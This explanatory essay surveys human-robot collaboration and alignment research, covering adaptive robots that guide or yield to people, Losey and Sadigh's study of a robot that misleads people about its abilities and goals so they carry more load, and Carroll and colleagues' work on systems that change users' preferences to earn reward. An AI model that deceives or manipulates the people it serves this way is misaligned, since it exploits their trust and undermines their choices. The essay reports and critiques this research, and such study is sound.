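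The researchers had the robot estimate how willing the person was to adapt, and then either guide them or give in. Their model of the person draws on Herbert Simon's idea that people lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. In the model, people remember only the last k steps. From these they work out which way of doing the task the robot has mostly followed, μ_R, and which they have mostly followed themselves, μ_H. At the next step they switch to μ_R with probability α, which represents their adaptability, and stick with μ_H with probability 1 − α. The model also includes a small probability of random actions.

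The robot starts by treating five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) as equally likely. Each time the person sees the robot turn the table one way but still turns it the other way, the robot multiplies each value's probability by 1 − α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Its average estimate of α drops from 0.5 to 0.25 after one refusal and to 0.17 after two.

Suppose the robot's way is worth 10, the person's way is worth 8, and each step of disagreement reduces both values by 10 per cent. Giving in at once is worth 8. Insisting for one more step is worth 10 if the person switches and 7.2 if they don't. The robot initially estimates a 0.5 chance that the person will switch, which makes insisting worth 8.6, so it insists. After one refusal, its estimate falls and insisting is worth only 7.9, so it gives in. This calculation ignores the chance that both switch at the same moment.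 Nikolaidis and colleagues solve the full problem as a POMDP in which α is the hidden part of the state, so the robot also considers what it will learn from the next disagreement.

They tested the method online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table. When person and robot chose the same direction, a video showed the table turning, and otherwise it stayed put. The researchers kept only people who started out preferring the worse method, and they encouraged that preference by saying that the table was already turned slightly towards it. Each person worked with one of three robots:

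- The fixed robot always turned the table its own way, so people had to go along with it to finish.
- The mutually adaptive robot estimated α and then guided the person or gave in.
- The cross-trained robot swapped roles with the person for a round, learned their preference and followed it.

By the final round, 13 of the 23 people with the adaptive robot had switched to the better method, compared with 6 of 23 with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048), but they were not significantly more satisfied with it. They rated it about as trustworthy as the cross-trained robot, or at most half a point lower on a five-point scale.

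The trust result is fragile because it only just reaches significance and depends on agreement with one statement after a short session. The difference in switching is larger. But the researchers assumed that the robot's way was better, and they did not compare guiding people with telling them about the sensor. A sentence of explanation might have changed more minds, and would have let people judge the reason for themselves.

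### What people learn from a robot that gives in

*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* uses the term co-adaptation for a process in which partners simultaneously change their behaviour or mental models while working together. Co-adaptation makes learning harder because each partner's evidence comes from the other, who is also changing.

In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues had the robot assume that people remember only the previous step (k = 1). In 23 per cent of cases, the person and robot switched back and forth like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. The robot switched to the person's choice just as the person switched to the robot's, so they disagreed again. When the person then went back to their original choice, it matched what the robot had done a step earlier, and the robot mistook this return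 to their own preference for adaptability. With k = 3, the robot could use the earlier steps to interpret the return correctly.

Longer memory doesn't help if people's willingness to adapt depends on what they have learned about the robot. In a second experiment, 43 people did the table task in two parts, and the robot discarded its estimate of α between them. The researchers expected people who saw the robot give in to trust it more and then be more willing to follow it. Their trust rose (p < 0.001), but only 13 per cent switched in the second part. They had also become more confident that they could do the task their own way.

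In a third experiment, 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in a simulated hallway, where either the person or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot in the table task, 79 per cent refused again in the hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Only half of those who had adapted in the table task did so again, and some of the others said they were on the correct side of the hallway and expected the robot to move.

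Some people may be more stubborn than others, which would also produce a link between the two tasks. The link was weak, with behaviour in the first task explaining about 12 per cent of the variation in the second. But people's explanations suggest that the robot had taught them to insist. The robot's model treats adaptability, α, as a fixed trait, so it cannot represent this change. Each time the robot gives in, it may be making its next partner less adaptable than it estimates.

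A robot that keeps learning has to decide how much old evidence to use. Suppose it has watched someone through 20 disagreements, and they switched in 10. The person then discovers that the robot gives in, and switches in only 1 of the next 10. If the robot pools all 30 disagreements, it estimates α, the probability that the person switches, at 11/30, or 0.37, though recent behaviour suggests 0.1. If it uses only the last ten, it detects the change. But for a person whose α had stayed at 0.5, ten observations would give an estimate with a typical error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for all 30. The robot also acts on its new estimate, which gives the person something new to learn, so using an accurate estimate can help make it out of date.

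A more recent user study, *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot (2025)*, found changes of this kind in physical handovers. A robot could simply let go once somebody pulls hard enough, but the study reports that people pull in different ways and that, over repeated handovers, some changed how they took the object. It recommends that the robot adjust its release to the user during the interaction. The study leaves the cause of the changes to future work, but the cause matters for the design. If people pull harder because the robot was slow to let go, the robot would be wrong to treat the harder pull as their natural preference.

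### A robot that gains by misleading people

The adaptive robot with the table revealed its preference by pushing for it. A robot can also influence people by misleading them about what it prefers or can do. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how this can result from ordinary planning, without anyone programming the robot to deceive.

In their example, a person and a robot are setting a table. Both want more plates on it, and each would rather the other carried them. On each of two turns, only one of them can carry plates, up to a maximum of two. Every plate earns each of them 1 point, and carrying u plates on a turn subtracts θu² from the carrier's reward. The robot's θ_r is 0.2 and the person's θ_h is 0.25. The robot knows both numbers, but the person knows only their own.

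What the robot should do depends on which of four models of the person it uses:

- The conservative model assumes that the person already knows the robot's objective.
- The optimistic model assumes that the robot can make the person believe it has any objective it likes.
- The rational model assumes that the person learns from the robot's actions and realises that it may have chosen them for effect.
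- The trusting model assumes that the person learns from the robot's actions but takes them at face value.

A second plate adds 1 to the robot's reward but subtracts a further 3θ_r, so a straightforward robot carries two whenever θ_r is below 1/3. If the robot carries only one, a trusting person concludes that θ_r is above 1/3 and that carrying is hard for the robot, so they carry two plates themselves. The robot then gets 3 − θ_r instead of the 4 − 8θ_r it would get for carrying all four. It gains from the trick whenever θ_r is above 1/7, as it is here.

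A rational person can work this out too, so they learn less from a single plate. The table gives the outcomes when the person starts out fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot. In the last two rows, the person behaves as the robot's model assumes.

| Model of the person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2, then 2 | none | 2.4 | 4 |
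| Optimistic | none | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | 2, then 2 | none | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

Taking the robot at face value halves the person's reward and leaves the table one plate short. Being suspicious protects the person only because they already have a good idea of what the robot can do. When Losey and Sadigh had the person start out believing that every θ_r from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, the robot brought one plate and the person carried two, even under the rational model.

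Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart, which a robot could also push. In five trials the robot always helped. In the other five it started by unbalancing the pole so that the person would take over. People did significantly more of the work in those trials (p < 0.001), though the pole was upright for less of the time. The robot's reward favoured both an upright pole and more effort from the person. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright, participants averaged 5.60 for the robot that always helped and 3.45 for the other. Their ratings of how well they understood the two robots did not differ significantly, even though they had been misled about the second robot's goal.

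The researchers wrote the unbalancing rule by hand to imitate their planner. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to such a robot, while the evidence that a planner would find the trick by itself comes from calculations and simulations. The researchers also think the trick could help people recovering from a stroke, who can come to rely too much on a robot that helps with every movement. A robot that holds back might get them to exercise. A patient could agree to this in advance, but a person setting a table with the robot has not agreed to be misled about the plates.

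In one simulation, the tactic helped both sides. A robot and a person were pushing a table to a target, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way to show how much weight it gave to avoiding effort. The person took over, and both did better overall than they did when the robot was conservative or optimistic. The simulated people had at first greatly underestimated that weight, which may be why such a blunt correction helped.

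Losey and Sadigh tested a remedy for only one of the dangers. If the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the robot wasted effort by pulling the table the wrong way, and the trusting model could do worse than the other two. Having the robot assume that people learn quickly reduced the loss, because it expected a small signal to be enough. This limits the harm from a wrong model but doesn't protect a trusting person from being misled. The conservative case suggests that a better protection is to make sure people know the robot's abilities and objective beforehand, so that it has no false belief to exploit.

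### Whose wishes count when wishes change

In an assistance game, the robot has no incentive to play the trick with the plates, because it shares the person's reward function and loses reward whenever they do. But the standard game holds that reward function fixed. If the robot's actions can change what the person wants, it can score well by making the person easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual decision problem to cover this. Micah Carroll had earlier led the first Overcooked study, and Dragan and Stuart Russell are among his co-authors here. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the transition function gives the probability of the next state. Theirs gives the next state and the person's next reward parameters together:

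T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

where s is the state, a is the AI's action and θ stands for everything about the person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. The same event can now earn different rewards from the same person at different times. The researchers call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person might come to have.

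In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob objects at first, but after seeing some he becomes a believer and wants more. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to his original views. Showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 by his original standards and +100 by a believer's. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0, there are ten steps, and Bob starts with his original views.

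| Whose standards count | Show it every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | +800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

Judging each step by what Bob wants at the time makes one bad step worth taking if it leads to nine he enjoys, even though the approach seems to respect his wishes. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning optimize something close to this objective, because they add up clicks over time and each click reflects the user's current state of mind.

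Judging a robot by what its partner later wants is also risky. The researchers describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice could end up content with a result that would have horrified her when she made the request.

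A system could instead keep to what the person wanted at the start. This protects Bob in the table, but if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him indefinitely, even though he would lose interest if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a reward model from a patient, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns when he might otherwise have begun to question them. People can also be wrong about whether they would like the life they want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike the life once he had it.

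The mathematics also can't determine which standard is right. If the system offered Bob piano practice that he hated at first and came to love, the numbers could be exactly the same, yet many people would want the system to keep offering it. Adding θ to the state makes the problem an ordinary one again only after somebody has decided which θ to use to evaluate each step.

Designers can partly reduce the incentive by making the system plan less far ahead. Over two steps, showing Bob the material is worth −100 + 100 when each step is scored by his standards at that moment, so the system gains nothing. But Carroll and colleagues find that shorter horizons can create other incentives to influence people. They compare eight definitions of alignment under changing preferences, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either encourages influence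 that people might object to or is so cautious that in many settings the best policy is to do nothing.

Their examples are small and built to bring out the conflict, so they don't show how often a real assistant would face it. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, since people manage, without a theory of whose wishes count, to help friends whose wishes change. But the examples expose a weakness in asking for permission, the safeguard in the off-switch game. By the time the assistant asks Alice whether to order the burger, it may already have persuaded her not to mind. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and concluded that alignment is better understood as a continuing process between people and machines, in part because machines may shape people's values as well as carry them out.

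### Whether a reward can stand for a value

Even a person whose wishes never changed might want things that a reward function can't express. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise several separate problems with what they call the preferentist approach, which treats values as preferences, preferences as a reward function, and alignment as maximising that function.

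One difficulty is that the noisily rational formula allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. For example, they react to how a choice is framed and weigh losses more heavily than gains. A designer can add known biases to the model but will probably miss some. A robot that tries to learn the biases along with the preferences faces a worse difficulty, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. In the mug example, a person with β = 1 who scores a left step at 0 and a right step at −1 behaves exactly like someone with β = −1 who scores them at 0 and +1. The second person wants the plate but usually does the opposite of what would get it. That explanation is absurd, but the steps alone can't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such cases either.

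A second problem, which Isaiah Berlin's view of values also raised for assistance games, is that a single number makes every pair of options comparable. Suppose someone can't decide between a job in teaching and one in medicine. If the two were exactly equal in value, an extra £100 a year for teaching should settle it, but for most people it wouldn't. A robot that saw them waver would infer nearly equal rewards, when the person has no common scale for comparing the two jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with several numbers, or with ranges that can overlap.

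They also object that rewards leave out people's reasons. People work out what they prefer by asking whether an action would be, say, kind, dangerous or unfair, rather than by consulting a stored list of preferences. Bajcsy's robot arm can learn that someone wants mugs carried low without knowing why, so it has no basis for guessing whether the same person would want a plastic cup carried low too.

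Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow the standards appropriate to its role instead of maximising anyone's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. On this view, when Alice asks for the burger, the assistant should do what we expect of a good assistant, which might be to remind her of her earlier request and then do as she says. The critique has had little effect on standard practice so far. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment (2026)* reports that current methods of training language models on human preferences still treat those preferences as if they were uniform and unchanging.

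Reward models have a good defence, and part of it comes from critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one consideration against another. Most of the robots' tasks in these experiments are like this. Someone who wants a cup carried lower, but not so low that it hits the laptop, can make that trade without questioning their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the noisily rational formula follows from assumptions about people with limited capacity to deliberate, and that it covers many kinds of feedback besides actions.

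A defender can go further and treat the reward function as a tool for choosing actions, without claiming that people's values consist of one. Some of the gaps then look fixable. A reward that depends only on the present moment can't express "water the plants once a day", but it can if the state includes a record of when the robot last watered them. A robot can represent a person torn between two jobs by keeping a set of reward functions and acting only where they agree, much as the cautious robot kept off the lava. A robot that follows the standards of a good assistant still has to learn what those standards require in a new situation. Its evidence will be people's judgements, so it will need some model of how people make them.

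The defence weakens as the robot's job grows. A robot that hands over mugs can treat the person's comfort as a number and ask about it again the next day. But a robot that plans someone's meals for ten years will affect what that person enjoys, and adding more reward functions to the set it considers would not determine which of the person's past or future tastes it ought to serve.
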